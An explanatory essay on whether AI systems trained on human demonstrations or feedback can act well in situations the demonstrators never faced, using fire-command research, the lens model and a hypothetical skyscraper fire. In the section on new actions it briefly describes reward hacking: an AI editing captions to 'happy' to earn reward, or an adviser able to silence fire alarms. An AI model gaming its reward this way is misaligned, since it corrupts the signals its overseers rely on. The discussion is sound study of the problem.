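# What human demonstrations can teach an AI about situations the demonstrators never experienced

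## Learning from people's choices, and the limits of their experience

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people. Some learn from demonstrations, which are records of what a person did in a situation, such as a driver's steering movements or an expert's written answer to a question. Others learn from feedback, in which a person rates or chooses between things the system did or might do. Designers use these methods because people can do, or at least recognise, many things that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a score for a computer to maximise. The helpfulness of a chatbot's answers is also hard to express as a score.

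The wider aim, which researchers call value learning, is to infer what people want from their demonstrations or feedback so that a system can act on it. A widely used system will eventually meet situations that none of its teachers faced, and in some of them a mistake will kill people. Whether the teachers' choices can guide it there depends partly on how people acquire good judgment and partly on how much of that judgment a machine can recover from a record of their choices.

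### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest method is imitation, also known as behaviour cloning. Designers collect many pairs of situations and the actions that the demonstrator took in them. They then adjust a model, usually a neural network, to find the policy (a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation) that makes the recorded actions most probable. The procedure does not use any information about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. This is often an advantage, because demonstrators do not have to explain themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup as the sort of knowledge that demonstrations capture and instructions do not.

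The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate when a robot acts on its own. A slight mistake takes the robot into a situation a little unlike the demonstrator's, its next prediction is a little worse, and eventually it reaches a situation that no demonstration covers. A low error rate on the recorded data therefore does not guarantee success in use.

One common remedy is an algorithm called DAGGER. The robot acts, the designers collect the situations it reached, an expert gives the right action for each, and the robot trains again on the enlarged set. This works well when the expert knows what to do in those situations. But an expert who doesn't know can still supply an answer, and the algorithm treats that answer like any other.

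Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation) under which the demonstrated behaviour scores at least as well as the alternatives. The system then plans its own actions to score highly by the same rule. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* compares this method with imitation, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot imitates the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at intersections the expert never visited. With reward inference, it can learn that the expert favours routes with high speed limits and few stop signs, and look for the same features on streets the expert never used.

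So there is a stronger case that reward inference can generalise beyond the demonstrations. But it has to explain behaviour as well as predict it, and most behaviour has more than one explanation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the method, identified this as a key issue, since a large set of reward functions can fit the same observed actions.

The explanation also depends on what the demonstrator believed at the time, which no record contains. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of reward inference, imagine a person who goes to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes that the person knew the opening hours, it will conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. This error does little harm if the system only has to predict similar trips, but it matters when the system has to act for the person somewhere else, where a walk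 and a drink require different trips.

### Learning from feedback

A person who cannot demonstrate a task can still give feedback on it if they can tell a better performance from a worse one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human overseers, who did not have to understand the algorithm, compared short segments of a system's behaviour. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that the function scored highly.

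Chatbot developers turned this idea into a three-step training method, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The model first learned to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. People then compared alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

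The formal idea of the usual reward model is that each answer has a score *r*, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances. Comparisons can therefore rank answers without showing that the best one is good enough to act on, which is a limitation if all the options are bad.

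Human feedback is now one part of this process among several, as Lambert describes in the November 2026 edition of the book. One openly documented recipe, Tülu 3, begins with about a million examples instead of 10,000, and other AI models wrote most of them. Developers also rely heavily on automatic rewards in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. No such program exists for decisions in an unprecedented emergency, so the standard there still has to come from human judgment, whether a developer collects it directly or another model passes it on.

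### Out of distribution

A new case is out of distribution if it is unlike the cases a system trained on. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines distribution shift as a change in the data between training and use. In one form, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

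The same paper uses traffic signs to show that a system can be unprepared in different ways. A car built for the European market may encounter a Chinese sign, which its designers never planned for, or a European sign so rare that only a few training images contained it. A designer who anticipated either problem could solve it with more photographs, because somebody already knows what each sign means. More photographs don't help if nobody knows the right response, and old examples don't help if a familiar sight now calls for a different response.

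### House fires and a skyscraper

Research on human expertise offers an example of that harder kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied professionals who judge well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to establish when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

Commanders of firefighting companies are among their main examples of real skill. Klein and two colleagues studied such commanders in the 1980s and found that they usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare at most two. The commanders drew on patterns they had learned over more than ten years, and they tested the option by imagining how it would work at the fire in front of them. If they saw a flaw, they modified the plan, and if they could not fix it, they went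 on to the next most plausible one. Their experience let them anticipate how flames would spread through a building and notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

Kahneman and Klein also briefly mention a case for which this experience does not prepare commanders: a skyscraper fire in which the building's supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Heat shielding keeps a fire from weakening the steel that holds the building up, and the commanders have had no opportunity to learn how a tower behaves without it.

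To add some invented detail to the case, suppose the shielding has come off the steel on several floors and nobody at the scene can see this. A commander who has fought house fires for twenty years sees a building that looks solid and a fire that looks local. Everything they have learned to watch for suggests that crews have time to go in, but the steel is heating far faster than they assume.

Suppose also that the commander has an AI adviser that has learned from full records of the commanders' house fires, including what they saw, what they ordered and how each fire ended. If it learned by imitation, it will probably recommend what the commanders did in the house fires most like this one, which was to send the crews in.

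An adviser that uses reward inference might do better. It might have inferred from the records roughly how much commanders care about occupants, crews and property. If it also had a separate model of how bare steel behaves in a fire, and a way to find out that the steel is bare, it could use those priorities to plan for a building the commanders had never seen. But the records may leave the priorities unclear. Suppose the commanders always pulled their crews out of a house that was about to collapse. They may have put their crews' lives above everything else, or they may have judged each time that anybody still inside was beyond rescue. Both explanations fit every house fire on record, but they can lead to opposite orders in a tower with two hundred people alive above the flames.

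The designers could also ask for feedback by describing a skyscraper fire to the commanders and having them choose between plans. The commanders would choose, but they would judge the plans using a sense of danger they developed in house fires.

### The argument from missing experience

Behind the example lies a general argument. It relies on the notion of a cue, an observable feature of a situation that a judge uses, knowingly or not, to reach a judgment. An unfamiliar situation is then one in which the cues a person learned are absent, appear in new combinations, or no longer mean what they meant. The argument has four premises:

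1. Skilled intuition is recognition of cues that people learned through practice and through feedback on the results of their own decisions.
2. In an unfamiliar situation those cues are absent or mean something else.
3. Demonstrators have no other capacity that reliably takes over there.
4. A learner can take from demonstrations only what the demonstrators' choices settle.

Therefore, demonstrations cannot teach a learner what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

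Premises 1 to 3 are about people. If they are true, a demonstrator's choices in an unfamiliar situation are not a reliable guide to anything. Premise 4 extends this limit to the machine, but only if it is read strongly, to mean that choices in ordinary situations also fail to reveal the relevant goals, as they did with the commanders who always withdrew. Otherwise, a supporter of reward inference can reply that a machine could learn people's goals from their ordinary choices and combine them with knowledge of the new situation to work out what to do. A parallel argument applies to feedback from raters.

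Each premise is open to doubt. Kahneman and Klein endorse the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's statement that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." But the commanders' habit of imagining a plan before ordering it suggests that experts use more than intuition, so a record of their decisions may contain more than recognition. It is also unclear whether this account, which grew out of research on chess players, applies to moral judgment.

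A situation can be unfamiliar in some ways and familiar in others, so it is too simple to say that learned cues fail in unfamiliar situations. Smoke still rises in a skyscraper, for example, and people who cannot breathe still need air within minutes. Not every cue will keep its meaning, and how much the cues can still guide an AI may vary a great deal from case to case.

Premise 3 is perhaps the easiest to attack, because people can also reason slowly from stated goals, rules or an understanding of causes. An engineer who has never seen a tower burn can still estimate how long unprotected steel will hold. Kahneman and Klein add that real experts can often recognise when a situation is anomalous, which would at least let them stop and call someone who knows more. The word "reliably" is still doubtful, since noticing a problem and solving it are different skills and a fire leaves little time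 for either.

Sun and van der Schaar lend some support to premise 4, since a policy learned from a fixed set of records, with no chance to try anything out, cannot be expected to go far beyond what those records cover. But few systems now start from demonstrations alone. A language model trained on structural engineering textbooks before any fire reports can apply that knowledge to the skyscraper fire, and it may use it to fill in, correctly or not, what the commanders' choices left open.

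## When expert intuition deserves trust

Much of the evidence for premise 1, that skilled intuition is learned recognition, comes from interviews with fire commanders. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes Klein's first interview, with a fire chief who said it would be short because he didn't make decisions. When Klein asked him to explain, the chief said he just followed protocol.

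### How fire commanders choose

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in firefighting. The researchers asked for challenging or unusual incidents because these seemed most likely to involve hard choices. Each officer first told the whole story. The researchers then arranged the events on a timeline, looked for every point where the officer could have acted differently, and asked which options the officer had considered and the reasons for each choice.

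The 32 incidents contained 156 of these decision points. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and went straight to the action that usually suited it. Officers compared options at only 18 points, and at the remaining 11 they had to devise a new option. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. The officers usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have considered.

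The researchers also looked for the kind of protocol the chief had in mind, a rule that a complete novice could safely apply, and found none. "Get out if the roof is about to collapse" is sound advice, but useless to somebody who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse.

The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. In this model, the commander recognises a familiar pattern in cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof. The pattern brings to mind a usual course of action and what to expect next. If the match is close, the commander gives the order. If something about the match seems doubtful, they first imagine carrying out the action, then adopt, repair or drop it.

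In one rescue from the study, the officer in charge evaluated several options by imagining them, all in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The usual harness fastens from the front, but she was face down. The officer imagined turning her over and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and decided that it would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawbacks. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which can fasten from the back.

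Firefighters had never used the belt in that type of situation, so the officer could not have recognised it as the standard answer. He worked out what each device would do to a body in that position, which is causal reasoning, even if it was quick and drew on long experience. Kahneman and Klein describe the model as combining an automatic process that produces an option with a deliberate one that tests it. A record of a commander's orders will therefore reflect deliberate reasoning as well as recognition, even if premise 1 is true of intuition.

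The test can miss problems, however. The officer had not imagined that a belt made for a sturdy firefighter in a heavy coat would be too loose for a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. A more worrying limitation is that commanders mainly run the test when the match seems doubtful. In the skyscraper with bare steel, the fire looks like one they know, so they may never imagine what could go wrong.

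One fire in the study was far outside the officers' experience. A tank ruptured at an oil pumping station, and companies from six small towns faced a wall of flame over 50 feet high with no water at the site. The officers decided by recognition at 10 of the 22 decision points there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. We would expect this from premise 1, although it is only one fire. The officers also made many of the decisions in groups, which probably encouraged them to discuss options openly.

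Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether those decisions were right, though they came across some errors of judgment. They relied on the officers' memories and did not formally check whether two researchers would classify the same decision the same way. They offered the model as a hypothesis to test. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers have since replicated it in several other fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations. These replications make the model a credible account of how experienced people choose under pressure, but they don't establish when those people choose well.

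### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

In Simon's account of intuition, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. The account applies both to a nurse who senses that a baby is ill and to a small child who recognises a dog. Kahneman and Klein infer from it that skilled intuition requires a regular environment and enough opportunity to learn its regularities.

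An environment is regular in this sense if it contains valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany the outcome that matters. A burning building very probably gives some early signs that it will collapse. Public information probably contains no such signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but can learn over time which bets are favourable.

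The opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a chess master spends 10,000 hours acquiring 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, whereas a child can learn to tell dogs from cats with far fewer examples. The commanders lack this opportunity in the skyscraper, even though heat weakens bare steel in a regular way.

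The psychologist Robin Hogarth added that some environments teach the wrong lesson. He called these environments wicked. Environments with prompt, accurate feedback are called kind. His best-known example of a wicked environment is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

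This example shows that recording the outcomes of demonstrations does not always make them safer to learn from. A file of the physician's cases would show a long series of correct predictions, and that record would favor training a system to copy him. To find the mistake, somebody would need to know how typhoid spreads or compare his patients with similar patients he had not touched.

Hogarth and colleagues later revised the idea. In an abstract quoted in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), they distinguish the setting where a person acquires information from the setting where they use it. An environment is kind if the two match and wicked if they do not. By this definition, a commander's experience can be kind for house fires and wicked for skyscrapers, even if all the feedback they received was accurate.

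The distinction may also help explain a disagreement about firefighting. Kahneman and Klein class it as an environment of fairly high validity. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise*, lists it among the wicked environments, where feedback is late or only weakly related to competence. Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the job. A commander who aims water at the source of a fire should see the smoke turn whitish within a minute, which is excellent feedback, but after letting a building burn to save its neighbours, the same commander will never see what would have happened otherwise.

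Watson also points out that some political forecasters do better than chance, although Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible. He thinks people can become experts in wicked environments by learning to reason slowly, for example by starting from how often similar events occur and regularly updating their estimates. If he is right, the two conditions limit intuition but not expertise as a whole.

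### Skill belongs to tasks

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why researchers who studied decisions were unimpressed by experts, while those who studied cognition were impressed. The first group had mostly looked at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the second had looked at fields such as physics. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Most of the professionals who did poorly have to predict what people will do, and they often learn the result late or never.

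Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for professionals having skill in some of their tasks and little in others, and they believe it is the norm. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1997 study of weather forecasters, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters. A designer may therefore gain more by identifying which forecasts anybody can make well than by looking for the best forecaster to learn from.

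It is also hard to identify the best demonstrators. Researchers who study professionals at work usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, prefer to define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. Their standard is more demanding, and nobody can meet it for an unprecedented disaster because nobody has a record of handling one. Colleagues could still give an opinion, but it would be about how the person handles ordinary fires.

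### The lens model

The lens model can be used to calculate how a judge's accuracy changes when cues change their meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a judge cannot directly observe what they want to know, such as tomorrow's weather or the severity of a disease, and has to infer it from cues, much as a person sees an object through a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

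To analyse such results, researchers fit two formulas, each of which is a weighted sum of the cues. One predicts the outcome as well as the cues allow, and the other predicts what the judge will say. Leaving out a term for anything the formulas miss, the lens model equation is:

achievement = G × Re × Rs

- Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
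- Re is the predictability of the environment, measured by how closely the best formula follows the outcomes.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, measured by how closely their judgments follow their own formula.

Suppose a commander judges how close burning buildings are to collapse, with an Re of 0.8, an Rs of 0.9 and a G of 0.95. Achievement is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the meaning of the cues changes so that G falls to 0.2, achievement falls to about 0.14, even though the commander is as consistent as before.

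A simplified case shows how G could fall so far. Imagine that there are only two cues, how far the flames have visibly spread and how long the fire has burned, and that they are unrelated to each other and measured on a common scale. The commander weights them 5 to 1. In houses the ideal weights are 7 to 4, which gives

G = (5×7 + 1×4) / √((5² + 1²) × (7² + 4²)) ≈ 0.95

Suppose that in the tower the visible spread is unrelated to the state of the steel, and only the time matters. The ideal weights are then 0 to 1, and the same calculation gives a G of 1/√26, or about 0.2. If a cue came to mean the opposite of what it used to, G could be negative, and the commander would tend to rank the most dangerous buildings as the safest.

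If the damage is hidden, Re is probably lower than the 0.8 used in the example, because the visible cues contain less information about the danger. Even a judge with ideal weights would then do worse. The short equation also leaves out a term that covers, for example, information that the judge uses but the researchers did not record. This term would help the commander little, adding only about 0.04 at its average value for experts in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a large review by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007).

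That review combined results from 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, G was 0.81, Re was 0.79, Rs was 0.80 and achievement was 0.55. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices did, but found no sign that the experts' weights matched the environment better. In these data, expertise therefore shows most clearly as consistency, which remains even when the cues no longer predict the outcome.

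Two of their other results complicate the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set out. Across all the studies, the weights people gave to cues matched the environment about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. Noise lowered people's accuracy, but it did not seem to stop them from finding sensible weights. People also improved with practice, and it helped to tell them how each cue was related to the outcome, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcomes helped.

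Most of these were laboratory tasks in which people learned over about a hundred trials, so they provide little evidence about what a fire commander learns from decades of feedback. But they suggest that premise 1 is too narrow, because people can learn cues from more than the results of their own decisions. Kahneman and Klein themselves count the fires that commanders have imagined and discussed as part of the commanders' experience. A commander who has learned from an engineer what bare steel does in a fire might look for different cues in the tower, even if he has never fought such a fire.

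### Why confidence gives no warning

Commanders can't sense a fall in G directly, so they can't adjust for it by feel. They can observe the cues and their own reaction to them, but G also depends on how the cues relate to the outcome in this kind of building. They can learn that relationship only from outside knowledge or from the results of many cases, and in the tower they may see no results before it collapses.

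Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the available information forms a coherent story, not on whether the information is any good. Several weak cues that repeat one another can make a person very sure. A solid-looking building and a small fire fit together as well in the tower as they did in a house, so a firefighter can feel just as confident there.

People also have quick intuitions in areas where they have no skill, and these can feel the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade at the end of university, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, about how gifted she seemed as a child, even though the age at which a child learns to read is a poor predictor of university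 grades.

Kahneman had encountered the same problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

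Some evidence does link confidence to expertise. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* reports an experiment on a moderately ill-structured problem in which experts were both more accurate and more confident than novices. Confidence may therefore help identify the better judge within a task that some people have mastered, but it is less useful for detecting when an expert has moved to a different task.

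Klein has also found that some professionals know their limits fairly well. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give judgments outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. Experts can notice an anomalous situation too, but only if something is visibly out of place. Kahneman and Klein agree that people are much worse at telling a sound intuition from a faulty one by introspection.

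A demonstrator's confidence is good evidence that they recognised a pattern, but it is evidence that they acted correctly only if the pattern still means what it meant when they learned it. A designer who discards hesitant demonstrations might improve a set of records from house fires, but with records from unfamiliar fires, they could be discarding the demonstrations of commanders who had noticed that something was wrong.

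Agreement between demonstrators can mislead in a similar way. Ten commanders who learned from the same kinds of house fire are likely to misread the skyscraper fire in the same way, and their unanimity would look like strong evidence that they were right. Averaging their answers removes individual mistakes but not an error they all share.

Under the lens model, a perfect imitator would gain little over the commander. A system that learned the commander's weights exactly and applied them consistently would have an Rs of 1, so its achievement would be G × Re. This would be 0.76 in house fires, compared with the commander's 0.68, and 0.16 in the tower, compared with 0.14. The system would also give its advice without the hesitation that might have led someone to check the steel.

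Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by how regular the environment is and by the person's history of learning it. For a training set, this means recording what kinds of cases each demonstrator had handled and how soon they learned the results. A confident order from a fire commander with twenty years' experience of house fires would then count for a lot at a house fire but much less at a high-rise fire.

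## What makes a situation unfamiliar

According to Premise 2, the cues people have learned are absent or mean something else in an unfamiliar situation. How far this is true depends on what is new. A commander's cues may work well in a building with far more people in it than usual, but fail in an ordinary-looking block with new panels on the outside.

For a similar reason, machine learning researchers distinguish covariate shift, such as the vision model's move from day to night, from concept shift. If x is what a system observes and y is the right answer, covariate shift leaves P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the observation, unchanged. Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same observation now has a different right answer.

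### New combinations

Suppose a commander has often opened up a house to let the smoke out, and has often fought fires in a strong wind, but has never done both at once. Opening a house usually makes it safer for the crew. In a strong wind, it can push the flames through the rooms where they are working. A simple formula shows what the commander's experience leaves open:

danger = a × opening + b × wind + c × (opening × wind)

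Opening and wind each equal 1 if present and 0 if absent. In every fire the commander has fought, at least one of them was 0, so the last term was 0 as well. The commander can learn a and b from those fires, but any value of c fits them equally well. If c is close to zero, the commander can add up what they know about each cue and get roughly the right answer when both are present. If c is large, they will get it wrong however many ordinary fires they have fought, and the mistake can kill people. This is still only a covariate shift, because the inputs are new but the formula is the same.

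A situation can also be unfamiliar because it combines goals that were separate in training. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In training, it earns rewards for enforcing the law in some cases and for making people happy in others, but no case involves both. When it later has to choose between them, its training does not determine the answer. Armstrong suggests that the AI might resolve the conflict by finding a broader goal behind both, such as the approval of its programmers.

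### Changed meanings and missing cues

In 2017 a fridge-freezer caught fire in a flat in Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block. The city's fire brigade told residents of such buildings to stay put because it assumed that a fire would not spread beyond one flat. According to Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*, the public inquiry found that this fire spread so quickly mainly because of aluminium panels with combustible material, which builders had added to the outside in a refurbishment. Because of these panels, a fire in one flat, which had been a sign that the neighbours could stay, now meant that they had to leave.

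The Justice Gap, an online magazine, reports that otherwise experienced commanders had received no training in the dangers of combustible cladding. It also quotes the inquiry's description of the stay-put policy as "an article of faith" within the brigade. A system that learned from the brigade's earlier fires would probably have learned the same policy.

This counts as concept shift for an observer who sees only a fire in a flat, but as covariate shift for one who also knows what the panels contain. Panels of that kind would always have burned, and only their presence was new.

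The same is true of the skyscraper with bare steel. Suppose a steel-framed building that looks solid has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing within the hour if its heat shielding is intact, and a 60 per cent chance if the shielding is gone. If 1 in 100 such buildings has lost its shielding, the overall chance of collapse is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60, or about 1.6 per cent. If an explosion has made it equally likely that the shielding is intact or gone, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 60, or just over 30 per cent. The steel behaves the same way in both cases, but for a commander who cannot see whether it is shielded, a solid appearance is now much weaker evidence that the building will stand. Designers can therefore turn some concept shifts into covariate shifts by recording more features, such as the temperature of the steel, provided somebody knows which features matter.

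Some situations are unfamiliar to everyone. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that generations of fire commanders had never anticipated the rapid collapse of the World Trade Center's towers. For years, engineers had assured them that the towers could withstand the impact of a Boeing 707, so what the commanders had learned from other people was also misleading. HeraldNet's *Sept. 11 report a jolt* cites the official commission's finding that almost no one on the morning of the attacks believed the towers were in danger of collapsing.

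The newspaper's interviews also include some counterevidence. One lieutenant said that the chiefs at the scene had called for an evacuation before the collapse, and was sure that somebody had realised the steel would weaken as the building burned. If so, they had used the properties of steel to predict a danger they had not learned about from any earlier fire. Another lieutenant's crew received the order to leave the north tower only when the south tower began to fall. The first collapse had become a cue, but it came just 28 minutes before the second.

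### New actions and higher stakes

A situation can also be unfamiliar because people have new options. Suppose a fire brigade acquires a robot that can enter a building that is about to collapse. The signs that commanders use to predict a collapse are still valid, but their recorded orders predate the robot, so an imitator has no example of sending it in. A system that uses reward inference might infer that the robot is useful, if the records show whether commanders used to hold back to protect their crews or because they thought nobody inside could be saved. Covariate shift and concept shift don't quite describe this problem, since both terms usually refer to cases where the set of possible answers stays the same.

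New abilities can also make a cue unreliable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". The captions always match the faces, so the AI doesn't need to tell them apart. If it later becomes able to edit captions, it can earn its reward by writing "happy" under an unsmiling face. Similarly, if an adviser could switch off fire alarms, a silent alarm would no longer be a sign that a building is safe.

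Higher stakes can make a situation unfamiliar even if every cue is the same. If a commander wrongly judges a building to be safe 1 per cent of the time, and everybody inside dies when that happens, the expected loss is 0.04 lives in a house with four people inside and two lives in a tower with two hundred. The commander is equally skilled in both cases, but an error rate that is tolerable for the house may be intolerable for the tower. We also can't determine from past orders how much risk to a crew the commander would accept to save two hundred people, because nobody has observed that trade-off at anything close to this scale.

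### Disasters that are missing from the records

A rare disaster need not be unfamiliar in any of these ways. Experts may understand its causes, know its warning signs and have a good estimate of its probability, even if most have never seen one. But people who learn about risks from experience tend to treat rare events differently from people who learn about risks by reading.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles for small amounts of money. Each student faced three of the study's six problems. Half the students read a description of each option, including the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making their real choice.

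In one problem, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned by sampling. Across the six problems, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. The students who sampled chose as if rare events, whether large losses or large gains, mattered less than their probability warranted.

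The students made a median of 15 draws, and on average 78 per cent of students encountered the rare event less often than its probability would predict. All 12 students who had encountered the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had encountered it at least as often as expected. Later draws also predicted the students' choices better than earlier draws did, which further reduces the influence of rare events, because they are seldom among the most recent draws.

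Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Fox and Hadar's objection that the difference comes from sampling error. People may respond sensibly to what they saw, but what they saw was unrepresentative. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not explain the whole effect.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) partly supports both sides. It combined 80 data sets containing more than 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and on one measure it nearly disappeared when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, since people missed at least one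 possible outcome in 36 per cent of trials. But in five of the six problems with enough data to check, a gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true probabilities.

The review also contains a little evidence about stakes. In one experiment with payments ten times higher, people typically drew 33 samples instead of 11, but a gap of 13 points remained. People may investigate more carefully when more depends on the answer, without losing the tendency entirely. Fire commanders also hear about disasters at other fires, so they start with knowledge that these participants lacked. The size of the gap in the laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of its size among commanders.

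A set of records can easily leave out a rare disaster by chance alone. Suppose a disaster occurs in 1 fire in 1,000, independently of other fires. The chance that 500 recorded fires contain no disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that they contain exactly one, which makes disasters look twice as common as they are, and a 9 per cent chance that they contain more.

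Suppose a precaution adds 1 unit of loss at every fire but prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen at 1 fire in 1,000 and add 5,000 units. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents an average loss of 5 units per fire. But in records without a disaster, crews who skipped it always had smaller losses, so a system that learns only from these results will learn to skip it. A statistician would be more careful, because 500 fires without a disaster are compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a disaster rate of up to about 6 in 1,000.

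Pooling records helps a system that learns from outcomes more than it helps an imitator. If ten commanders have each fought 500 fires, at least one has almost certainly seen the disaster, but about six have not. If those six have become less cautious as a result, an imitator that follows the majority will too. Even a large pool may be useless if the fires are not independent. No number of fires in buildings without combustible panels would show how often fires in buildings with them burn out of control.

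When the true probability is available from another source, designers can supply it directly. Asking people to choose after they read the number is less reliable, because the students who read descriptions tended to err in the opposite direction. Only 36 per cent of them chose an 80 per cent chance of 4 points over 3 points for certain, although the gamble was worth more on average.

### When concepts come apart

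So far, it has been clear what counts as a good result. Armstrong, whose research centres on extending human values to new situations, studies cases where this is no longer clear. He calls it model splintering when the concepts that define a goal break down as the model of the world behind them changes. In the AXRP interview, he describes a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change in what people think the world contains.

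Some concepts have one clear successor. Physicists still use the concept of energy after Einstein, though it has changed slightly. The everyday idea of temperature has more than one successor, since it led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together, such as smiling, feeling content and telling a survey that one is happy. However, a person with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever without feeling content.

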